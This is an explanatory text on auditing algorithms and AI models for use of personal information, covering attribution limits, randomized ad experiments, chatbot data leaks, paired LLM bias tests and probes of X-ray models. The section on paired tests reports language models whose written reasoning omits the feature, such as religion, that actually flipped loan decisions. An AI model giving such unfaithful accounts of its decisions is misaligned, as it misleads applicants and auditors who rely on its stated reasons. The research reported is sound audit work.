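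For a yes-or-no feature, the alteration makes the proportions equal in both groups. B is present for 80% of applicants with diabetes and 5% of the others, so in the altered data it is present for 42.5% of each group. If the changes fall evenly across incomes, 45 high-income applicants with diabetes lose B and become eligible for a loan, while 180 other high-income applicants gain B and become ineligible. If accuracy means agreement with the lender's original decisions, it falls from 100% to 77.5%. The indirect influence of diabetes is therefore 22.5 percentage points, while its direct influence is 0.

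The auditor needs to know who has diabetes, but she doesn't need to inspect the model's internals or retrain it. Like the influence of an inner step, the result doesn't measure harm. It also doesn't separate illicit information from useful information correlated with it. If people with diabetes earned less, the procedure would alter incomes too, and a model that used only income would show an indirect influence of diabetes. A high score is therefore a reason to check which features produce the effect.

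A low score doesn't rule out influence. Adler and colleagues obscure one feature at a time and acknowledge that this can't guarantee that all influence is removed. For example, if two features reveal diabetes only in combination, the procedure would leave both unchanged and find no indirect influence, even if the model relied on them.

### When attributions are no better than guesses

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such conclusions can be as unreliable as guesses.

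Their theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

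Suppose a lender scores applicants only by their monthly spending at a pharmacy. By completeness, the credit for spending must equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If an applicant who spends $50 gets the average score, spending gets zero credit, whether her score would stay the same or drop sharply if she spent $55.

The general proof works in a similar way. Take any pattern of behaviour near an applicant, such as a score that falls as spending rises, and any amount of credit. A sufficiently rich class of models contains one with both, because changing the model's outputs far from the applicant alters the credit without altering anything near her. An auditor who sees only the credit therefore can't tell whether the score rises or falls. For any test she might use, let sensitivity and specificity be its worst-case rates of correct answers for models that have a given behaviour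 and for models that have a specified alternative. The theorem then says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than what she could achieve by ignoring the model and tossing a coin.

The theorem applies only if the feature takes more than a few values and the reference data include some values outside the range the auditor is asking about. The class of models must also be able to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do and linear models can't. Finally, the auditor must have no information besides the attribution. The result doesn't apply directly to the lender's rule, because B is either present or absent, but it could apply to a neural network that reads how much people spend on each product.

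The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks trained on five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three sets of images. They checked whether attributions could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images. The problem therefore also occurs in trained models, though these tests concern small changes to a feature, and an auditor may have a different question.

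The remedy Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a score depends on spending near $50, an auditor can try *n* random amounts in that range and see whether the score ever changes. She will never report a dependence that doesn't exist. Her chance of missing a real one is at worst

(1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the size of the effect, δ is the width of the range and L is the steepest slope the model can have. For example, if ε is 5% of the largest change that the slope allows over the range, each query has at least a 10% chance of finding the effect, and 22 queries will miss it less than 10% of the time. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that may act together. In an example with ten features, about 20,000 queries were enough to detect over 90% of real effects.

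Another reply is that attributions can be useful if the auditor knows the model is simple. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. The paper proves that interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can give almost any predictions elsewhere and still produce the same SHAP values. This remains true for any finite number of explained cases. But SHAP is informative if the tree's depth has a known limit, since a tree with at most K levels of questions can give at most 2ᴷ different outputs. Even for simpler functions, SHAP can be uninformative when two features always coincide, as B and C do.

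Günther and colleagues found that one kind of explanation remains informative for complex models, namely the closest case that would get a different decision. If it is the closest, every case nearer to the applicant gets the same decision as she did. Search programs usually find a close case without a guarantee that it is the closest.

These results are a greater problem for an applicant who receives only a list of reasons than for an auditor. An auditor with white-box access can check a tree's depth, and one with black-box access can follow up an attribution by changing B and rerunning the model. Attributions can also mislead when the audited party controls what the auditor sees. The auditor should state how she calculated them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to their mathematical assumptions, and propose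 a ten-item checklist for reporting them. One choice to report is the value function, v. Without it, a reader told that B scored −0.29 would not know that the interventional figure was −0.64.

### Attribution for text

A language model that reads an application letter has no separate input for health or race. An attribution method could give credit to individual words, but an auditor is more likely to care about a concept that many words convey together. Attribution to a concept is also hard to check, because nobody knows how much the concept affected the output.

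Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built test data in which a concept's effect on a model's output is known. They wrote causal models for disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence prediction, and had a language model turn each set of facts into text. To create a comparison text, they changed one concept, such as a candidate's race, let the change affect whatever depended on it, and generated the text again with everything else fixed. The difference between a model's outputs on the two texts is that concept's effect, including effects that pass through other concepts.

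They then compared these effects with the scores from several explanation methods on five models, checking how accurate the scores were and whether each method ranked the concepts in the right order. The best methods overall used the internal representations of a model trained for the task to find real examples that resembled the changed text, but even these left substantial room for improvement. The texts are synthetic, so the methods may do better or worse on real letters.

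The comparison texts also showed that models trained on the data reproduced the effects built into it, while some general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, hardly reacted to demographic concepts. Toker and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained those models to be less sensitive to such concepts.

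## Testing a deployed system from outside

The methods above assume that an auditor can inspect a model, or at least run it as often as she likes on data she chooses. Someone testing an online service from outside usually can't do either. She can open accounts, visit pages and fill in forms, then see the adverts, prices or decisions that come back. But she can't reset the system to an earlier state, and other users and advertisers keep changing it during the test.

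A woman who reads about diabetes on a health site may then see adverts for glucose meters on a news site. The news site's advertising network may know about her reading, or the manufacturer may be advertising to everyone that week, or to everyone of her age in her city. Records from thousands of people would not settle the question. Readers of diabetes pages could see more of these adverts than other people because they are older on average and the manufacturer targets older people. An auditor can rule out such explanations only by intervening, which means deciding at random who reads about diabetes.

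### Information flow experiments

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, worked out what an outsider can conclude from such an intervention. They started from *noninterference*, a standard from computer security. A system has noninterference if its visible outputs have the same probabilities whatever the protected inputs are, as long as the other inputs stay the same:

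Pr(outputs | protected = a, others = c) = Pr(outputs | protected = b, others = c) for all a, b and c

They proved that a system violates this condition exactly when the protected inputs have a causal effect on the outputs while the other inputs are held fixed. An auditor can therefore use the methods that scientists use to test whether a drug has an effect:

1. Create many units that are as alike as possible. For a website, these can be fresh browsers with no history or cookies, each controlled by a script and posing as a new visitor.
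2. Choose half of them at random and give them the treatment, such as visiting pages about diabetes. The rest form the control group.
3. Handle the two groups identically in every other way, and record what each browser receives.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

Because browsers are assigned at random, any other difference between them can coincide with the treatment only by chance, which becomes less likely as the number of browsers grows.

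Tschantz and his co-authors recommend a *permutation test* for the last step. Suppose four browsers that visited diabetes pages receive 5, 4, 3 and 2 adverts for glucose meters, and four control browsers receive 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the visits had no effect, the same eight numbers would have appeared however the auditor had divided the browsers. There are 70 ways to divide eight browsers into two groups of four, and only the actual division gives the first group a lead this large. The *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the visits have no effect, is therefore 1/70, or 1.4%. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. With six browsers in two groups of three, there are only 20 possible divisions, so the p-value could not be below 5%.

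The permutation test remains valid when units affect each other, whereas many other tests assume that they don't. Browsers that draw on the same supply of adverts may affect each other. In four trials, Tschantz and colleagues found that browsers running alone received a wider variety of adverts than browsers running alongside seven others (37 different adverts against 25 in the first trial).

Tschantz and his co-authors proved that no black-box method can establish for certain either that information flows or that it doesn't. An auditor can't be certain that it flows, because a system that ignored her inputs could have produced the same outputs by coincidence. She can't be certain that it doesn't, because a system that produced the same outputs might have reacted to an input she never tried. Statistics largely solve the first problem, since a coincidence across hundreds of randomly assigned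 browsers is very unlikely, but they can't rule out a reaction to an untested input.

### Visits to health sites and Google's adverts

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) built AdFisher, a program to run these experiments on Google's adverts. Google's Ad Settings page showed users the interests Google had inferred about them. The researchers wanted to know whether adverts could depend on something the page didn't show.

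In one experiment, 500 browsers visited the 100 most popular websites about substance abuse while another 500 waited. All 1,000 then collected text adverts on the *Times of India* website. The researchers could run only ten browsers at once, and adverts change over time, so they ran 100 batches of ten and compared browsers only within a batch.

AdFisher trained a classifier on 900 of the browsers to tell from the adverts which group a browser belonged to, then tested it on the other 100 to guard against chance patterns. The researchers did not decide in advance which adverts to look for. The classifier was right for 81% of the 100 test browsers, compared with 50% for guessing, and the p-value was below 0.00005 after correction for the number of experiments. The clearest difference was a set of adverts for a drug and alcohol clinic called Watershed, which appeared over 3,300 times in the group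 that had visited the substance abuse sites, about 16% of its adverts, and never in the control group. Yet Ad Settings listed no interests for any of the browsers. Three variations of the experiment, including one on the *Guardian*'s website, also gave significant results.

| Topic of the sites visited | Classifier's accuracy | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 81% | Yes |
| Disability | 75% | Yes |
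| Mental disorders | 59% | No |
| Infertility | 57% | No |
| Adult websites | 52% | No |

The experiment shows that visits to health-related sites affected adverts on a news site, but not that anyone inferred an addiction. Watershed's own website was among the 100 sites, so the clinic may have paid to advertise to people who had visited it. Datta, Tschantz and Datta could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible, because they tested Google and its advertisers as a single system. Many people would object in either case, because visiting a clinic's website changed the adverts shown in an unrelated part of life. But a regulator would need to know who was responsible, which would require access to the companies' records.

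In another experiment, the researchers set the gender on the Ad Settings page to male for half of the browsers and female for the other half, then had all the browsers visit job sites. Adverts for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group.

### Phone numbers given for security

Facebook users can protect their accounts with *two-factor authentication*, in which Facebook sends a code to their phone when they log in. Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, tested whether advertisers could then use the phone number to reach them. ("PII" stands for personally identifying information.)

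Advertisers on Facebook can upload a list of phone numbers or email addresses and show an advert to the matching users. In early 2018, Facebook gave them an estimate of how many active users a list would reach. If adding a phone number to a list raised the true count behind the estimate, Facebook must have linked that number to a user.

Facebook obscured the estimates, so the researchers first worked out how. They found that it rounded the true count in steps of two, added random noise from a range of 20 values, and rounded the result to a multiple of ten. The noise depended on the uploaded list, so they could add different fake numbers to a list and get 1,225 differently distorted estimates of the same count. They then chose a list for which one more user would push the count up to the next step. An increase of two shifts the estimates by a tenth of the noise range, so about 123 of the 1,225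 estimates should rise above the lowest value shown. If the number of estimates at that value fell by more than 90, the researchers counted it as a match. In a trial, the method matched all five of the researchers' own phone numbers and email addresses and none of the fake ones.

For the main tests, the researchers bought new SIM cards and checked that advertisers could not already reach anyone through the numbers. They then gave each number to Facebook in only one way, with the account's privacy controls at their strictest, and checked regularly whether advertisers could now use it. They used looser settings only for the number added to a profile, which served as a baseline.

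| How Facebook got the contact details | When advertisers could use them |
|---|---|
| User added them to a profile | Within 6 days |
| User gave a number to the Messenger app | After 9 days |
| User gave them for alerts about unfamiliar logins | After 17 days |
| User gave a number for two-factor authentication | After 22 days |
| A friend's phone uploaded its contacts | Within 36 days |
| User gave a number to WhatsApp | Not after a month |
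| An advertiser uploaded them with a known email address | Not after a month |

As a further check, Venkatadri and colleagues paid for adverts aimed at the phone numbers that had become usable. The account owners received adverts aimed at the numbers they had given for two-factor authentication and login alerts, and at the number from a friend's contacts.

This study had only a handful of accounts and no random assignment, but it is still convincing. Each number was new, and the researchers had confirmed that it matched no user before they gave it to Facebook, which leaves few other explanations for the change. With so few accounts, the study can show that Facebook sometimes used security numbers for advertising, but not how often.

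In July 2019 the US government sued Facebook on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019), one of the six counts concerned the use of two-factor phone numbers for advertising. The complaint, as quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*, alleged that Facebook "did not effectively disclose" this use between November 2015 and March 2018. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The Commission based the penalty on about 900 million views of pages with other allegedly deceptive statements, so the amount doesn't show how seriously regulators took the use of phone numbers. The charge was also narrower than an objection based on contextual integrity, which could apply to this use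 of a security number even if Facebook had disclosed it.

### Chats with AI assistants

People now tell AI assistants many things they once typed into search engines, often in more detail. Several 2026 studies show that information about these conversations reaches advertising and analytics companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), which covers users' identity as well as the content of their conversations, examined 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one third party during an ordinary session. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot websites, including some for health and legal advice. They entered similar prompts on each site, such as a request for a dentist or a description of anxiety symptoms, and searched the outgoing traffic for the text.

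Twenty-one of the sites sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts. This often happened because tracking scripts routinely read the title of a web page, which on a chatbot's site may be a summary of the user's question. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked such content, 11 also sent trackers the user's email address. These studies show that outside companies received the information, but not that it changed an advert, a price or an offer.

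Some companies' policies let them use personal information outside the context it came from. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Meta says it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise adverts across its platforms. OpenAI chooses adverts in ChatGPT mainly by their relevance to the current conversation. It says that advertisers don't receive raw conversations or memories, though *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that advertisers can install a script that reports page views and purchases to OpenAI.

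The closest experiment tested adverts in the tools that AI agents use to search and shop. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) sent four queries to each of 171 tools and repeated them in five rounds. They measured the overlap between two sets of adverts as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.938, which shows how much the adverts vary by chance. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the purpose of the query, for example by asking to buy something online, lowered it by 0.40. The adverts therefore depended on the query, but an advert can match the current query without using information from another context.

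Other audits vary who the user appears to be. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes personas that differ in a single attribute, such as living in Texas instead of Arizona. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) puts a short self-description before a shopping question and keeps its phrasing constant, so that only the persona changes. This tests the effect of what the user mentions in the same message, but not of what she told the assistant for another purpose.

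Apparently no published experiment has tested whether a private chat changes what the user later sees elsewhere. AdFisher's design would suit this question. An auditor could open several hundred accounts, have a random half ask an assistant about diabetes, and compare the adverts and prices that all the accounts later receive on other sites. AdFisher's control browsers waited, but here the control accounts should chat about something harmless for the same length of time, because otherwise a difference could come merely from using the assistant. A similar design can test the use of an assistant's stored memories.

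### Paired tests of language models

A language model that makes decisions is easier to test, because an auditor who can query it can send the same application twice with one detail changed. The harder problem is knowing which detail to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated both tasks. They were looking for what they call *unverbalized biases*, meaning features that shift a model's decisions but rarely appear among the reasons it gives. Their program works as follows:

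1. **Propose features.** It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests features that might affect decisions, such as an applicant's religion or writing style. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
2. **Write the pairs.** For each feature, a language model edits applications into two versions, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes or reverses it. Another model checks whether the edits changed anything else. This check removed 42% of the proposed features.
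3. **Drop openly stated reasons.** If the tested model already gives a feature as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers, the program stops testing it.
4. **Compare decisions.** The tested model decides on both versions of each application, starting with 20 applications per group and doubling the number at each stage.
5. **Test for a consistent shift.** The program applies *McNemar's test* to the pairs in which the decision flipped.
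6. **Correct for the number of features tested.** The more features the program tries, the stronger the evidence it requires for each.
7. **Check the reasons again.** It reports a feature only if the model gave it as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

McNemar's test ignores pairs with the same decision on both versions. If the feature has no effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. Let b be the number of applications approved only with the feature and c the number approved only without it. The test statistic is

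(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose 100 decisions flip, 65 in favour of the feature and 35 against it. The statistic is 30²/100 = 9, and a value this large would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. That would be convincing if the auditor had tested one feature, but searching through many features produces false alarms, as in proxy fishing. The program therefore uses the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of features. With 50 features the threshold is 0.1%, so this result would not be significant.

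The researchers tested seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided which of 1,336 job applicants to interview, which of 2,500 loan applications to approve and which of 1,500 students to admit to a university. The loan and university applications were synthetic. In the loan task, the program reported these shifts:

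| Applicants the models favoured | Models | Increase in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| People with proficient English | Both Gemma models, Gemini | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| People who wrote formally | Both Gemma models | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minorities | Claude, QwQ | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Members of minority religions | Claude | 3.7 |

Hiring and admissions showed similar patterns for gender and race. To check the program, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular features, secretly in half of the cases and openly in the other half. The program detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly left out all the open ones.

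Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave users to decide whether it is wrong. For example, good English might matter for some jobs, but a norm against considering religion in loan decisions would rule out Claude's preference for minority religions as well as a preference for the majority religion.

### What a model's stated reasons are worth

The models in this study wrote out their reasoning before each decision. If that text reliably showed what affected the decision, an auditor could read it instead of running experiments.

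A model's stated reasoning may not reveal that it used personal information. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Its reasoning for the rejection was that the applicant's debt was too high relative to his income, while its reasoning for the approval was that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation mentioned religion. The debt was identical in both applications, so it can't explain the different decisions, but a reader who saw only one explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

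Across 2,500 applications, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. Some of the other 87.6% may have flipped because of randomness in the model's answers, so they don't all show the model leaving out its real reason. The published p-value implies roughly 350 flipped pairs, of which about 220 favoured the minority religion and 130 the majority, so the net effect of religion was about 90 decisions. The reasoning cited religion in about 43 of the 350. Even if all 43 were among those 90, it would still have omitted religion in more than half of them.

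A mention of protected information is also hard to interpret. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' demographics, and in loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The program counts such a dismissal as a stated reason, so it would not report a model that called religion irrelevant but was influenced by it. For an auditor, that model would be at least as worrying as one that didn't mention religion. A language model judged what counted as a stated reason. It agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 sampled cases, and in most of the others it labelled something a stated reason when they did not.

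Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make the reasons it gives more complete. QwQ-32B, which had such training, gave 97.0% of the proposed features as reasons for its loan decisions, and a related model without it gave 97.2%. The program found the same number of unverbalized biases in each.

A model's explanation is useful mainly for suggesting what to test. If it lists an applicant's illness as a reason for rejection, the auditor should test illness first, though only a paired test can show whether it made a difference. If illness is missing from the explanation or described as irrelevant, the auditor has learned very little about whether it affected the decision.

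### What a null result leaves open

An experiment that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. If an auditor tries 300 pairs of applications and no decision flips, the true rate of flips among similar applications could still be 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no flips about 5% of the time. When AdFisher's researchers repeated the gender experiment two months later, the adverts for highly paid jobs appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to the male group, yet the overall result was not statistically significant. The advertiser may have bought fewer adverts but still treated men and women as differently as before.

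A test that finds no use of personal information may have stopped too early or missed the relevant conditions. Venkatadri and colleagues warn that their failure to find advertising use of a WhatsApp number doesn't rule it out in other situations. They watched that number for about a month, but a number from a friend's contacts took up to 36 days to become usable, so a month may have been too short. A company might also recognise a test and behave differently, for example if it sees hundreds of browsers sharing one internet address.

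An experiment can't detect the use of information that nobody thought to vary. The program built by Arcuschin and his co-authors tests only the features that a language model suggests after reading 30 applications. In the lender example, a language model might suggest illness or income but would be unlikely to suggest the particular pattern of pharmacy purchases behind feature B.

McNemar's test can also miss masked use, because it detects a change only when more decisions flip in one direction than the other. The retailer described earlier sent baby adverts to pregnant customers who looked at adverts and to customers who weren't pregnant and didn't look at them. If an auditor switched the pregnancy signals in all 1,000 customer records, every decision would flip, 500 in each direction, and the test statistic would be (500 − 500)²/1,000 = 0. She could detect the masked use by also submitting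 identical records twice and comparing how often decisions flip with and without the change.

An edit can leave personal information in the input if other details also reveal it (redundant encoding). If an auditor deletes "I have diabetes" from a loan application that also mentions insulin, the model may penalise both versions equally.

Edits can also change too much. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same qualifications but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But besides names, titles and pronouns, the male and female versions also differed in stereotyped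 descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women.

The researchers tested the effect of the name, title and pronouns separately from that of the descriptions, using 300 résumés and four of the models. With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter's role and one of the four in the expert's. The male descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Both changes moved the estimates in the same direction in this study. If they had opposite effects, they could have cancelled out, and an auditor who changed them together might have concluded that gender made no difference.

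## Information encoded inside a model and information it acts on

Removing mentions of an applicant's diabetes from a loan application can leave other clues to it in the text. An auditor with white-box access to the model that reads the application can instead look for information about the diabetes in the model's internal state, remove it there and see whether the decision changes. Only the removal test can show that the model uses the information, because a model can encode information without using it.

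### How a probe reads an internal state

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer combines the activations it receives into an output. In one common network for reading X-rays, the last layer receives 1,024 activations. For each disease, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

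Nobody chooses what these numbers represent. Training on recorded diagnoses does little to remove other information in the image unless that information worsens the network's scores. A network trained only to detect pneumonia may therefore also encode the patient's age or sex.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads such information from the activations. To build one for sex, a researcher would do the following:

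1. Freeze the trained network so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on X-rays of patients whose sex she knows, and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a classifier, usually a weighted sum, to predict sex from these activations.
4. Test the classifier on other patients.

Researchers usually report the result as an *AUC*, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen person outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

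### Why a readable fact may have no effect

Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a small network whose last layer receives only two numbers, *a* and *b*. Let *r* measure how easily an applicant can afford the loan, and let *d* be 1 if she has diabetes and 0 otherwise. Training happens to produce *a* = *r* + *d* and *b* = *r* − *d*. The table compares two possible last layers for applicants with *r* = 3.

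| Applicant | *a* | *b* | First model's score, *a* + *b* | Second model's score, *a* + 3*b* | Probe, *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

The probe identifies everyone with diabetes and works equally well on both models because they have the same activations. But only the second model uses this information, taking two points off the score of anyone with diabetes. In the first model, diabetes cancels out and the score is always 2*r*.

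Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a probe's success in detecting a patient's trait is necessary but not sufficient to show that a medical imaging model uses that trait. The probe succeeds whether or not the model's disease score tracks the trait. The score and the probe may depend on the same activations but weight them differently, so the information the probe detects can be irrelevant to the score.

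A failed probe is more informative, at least at the last layer. The disease score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so a probe of the same form should detect any trait that the score closely tracks. A failure at an earlier layer is less informative, because later layers can combine the activations in ways that a weighted sum can't.

### Race in X-rays

The best-known case of unrequested information is in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), which showed that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from scans, although radiologists are not known to be able to. In the preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the team trained networks to predict race from three large collections of chest X-rays. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.97 to 0.99, and 0.96 to 0.98 when they tested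 each network on the other hospitals' X-rays.

The team then looked for an explanation and mostly ruled out the obvious ones:

- **Body mass.** Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55.
- **Disease.** Predicting it from the diagnoses gave at most 0.61.
- **Bone density.** Networks trained on images with the brightest areas, such as bone, cut to a uniform level still reached 0.94 to 0.96.
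- **One part of the image.** Blacking out any ninth of the image made almost no difference, and most single ninths were enough for an AUC above 0.8.
- **Visible anatomy.** Networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

How well a model can predict race depends on the kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well, and that their predictions of race did not carry over reliably to other hospitals. These predictions seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients.

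These networks had been trained to recognise race, so their success shows only that the images contain the information. To find out whether a network learns race without being trained to, Banerjee and colleagues trained one to detect disease, froze it and attached a probe for race. The probe's AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They concluded that disease models were likely to learn cues to race and use them in their decisions. They also warned that radiologists, who can't see race in the image, could not notice if a model misclassified Black patients because of their race.

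### What the race probe measured

Glocker and colleagues tested this conclusion on the same patients from two of the collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Their main addition was a set of comparison networks that could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. One had trained only on everyday photographs and had never processed an X-ray. Another had random weights and no training at all. They attached the same kind of probe to each, with these results on CheXpert:

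| Network that supplied the activations | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race almost equally well from the disease model and from the network trained on photographs, so its success is weak evidence of what the disease model learned. Much of the information is already in the X-ray, and even a random transformation preserves some of it. An auditor who reports a probe's accuracy without such a comparison can easily mistake information in the data for something the model learned.

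Glocker and colleagues then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the ordinary model, which suggests that race adds little to the diagnosis. It also predicted race much better than the probe on the ordinary model did, with an AUC about 0.17 higher. This gap suggests that the ordinary model encodes race less strongly than a network trained to predict it.

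In the network trained on all three tasks, sex, disease and race mostly lined up with different main directions of variation in the activations. In the ordinary disease model, race showed no obvious pattern along the main directions, although statistical tests found some differences between racial groups in the disease scores.

Among CheXpert patients with a finding, the disease model wrongly labelled 20% overall and 23% of Black patients as having none when it used one cut-off for everyone. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate for Black patients was 25%. When Glocker and colleagues redrew the test sets so that the racial groups were similar in age and in how common disease was, the rates for Black patients fell to 20% in CheXpert and 21% in MIMIC-CXR. Most of the difference between groups therefore came from who was in the test sets.

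Redrawing the test set left another difference almost unchanged. For fluid around the lungs, the CheXpert model detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before the change, and 72% and 78% after it. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak links. The difference could also come from the labels, for example if doctors had systematically misdiagnosed some groups. The study weakens the argument from the probe but doesn't settle whether race affects the model's diagnoses.

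### Editing the internal state

A direct test is to change the information inside the network, leave the rest alone and see whether the output changes. This resembles the measure of influence in the definition of proxy use, except that the auditor changes a pattern of activations instead of the result of a written step.

Researchers often find that a concept corresponds roughly to a *direction* in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases. With the activations written as a list *v*, the edit for a single direction is

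v′ = v − (v·u − c) u

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1. The *projection*, v·u, measures how far the activations lie along that direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries in *v* and *u*. The edit replaces this value with *c* and changes nothing at right angles to *u*. Setting *c* to zero is the simplest form of *erasure*. Another choice for *c* is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections.

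For the two-number network, and applicants with *r* = 3, the edit works as follows:

1. Average the activations of each group. They are (4, 2) with diabetes and (3, 3) without.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get (1, −1), and divide by its length, √2. The direction *u* is about (0.71, −0.71).
3. Calculate the projections. They are 1.41 with diabetes and 0 without, so the midpoint *c* is 0.71.
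4. Apply the formula to each applicant. Both (4, 2) and (3, 3) become (3.5, 2.5).
5. Run the last layer on the edited activations.

The first model still gives both applicants a score of 6. The second model now gives both 11. Before the edit, it gave 10 to the applicant with diabetes and 12 to the other. The edit reveals a difference between the models that the probe could not detect.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, ran a related test on 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. They trained classifiers to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, from the activations of six image networks that had never trained on these X-rays. They then removed one patient characteristic at a time from the activations, retrained the classifiers and measured how much the AUC fell.

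| Characteristic | AUC of a probe for it | Average fall in AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the 24 characteristics for a probe to read but made almost no difference to the findings, while heart failure was harder to read and made the most difference. The best predictor of a drop was how strongly the characteristic was associated with the finding in patients' records, which explained about half of the variation. Including how well a probe could read the characteristic barely improved the prediction.

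The classifiers were still more accurate for some racial groups than others, with an average gap of 0.069 between the highest and lowest AUC. Removing race hardly changed the gap in the six networks (from 0.071 to 0.070). Unequal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses race. Kim and colleagues think the gap more likely comes from differences in how often the findings occur in each group and what they look like, together with chance variation in the smaller groups.

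In this test, a small fall in accuracy shows that the retrained classifier can do without race. The original classifier may still have used it, because retraining lets a classifier rely on other activations that carry overlapping information. The test would also miss a use of race that changed some patients' scores without making the ranking less accurate. It used frozen networks, whereas hospitals often use networks that developers have trained further for the task.

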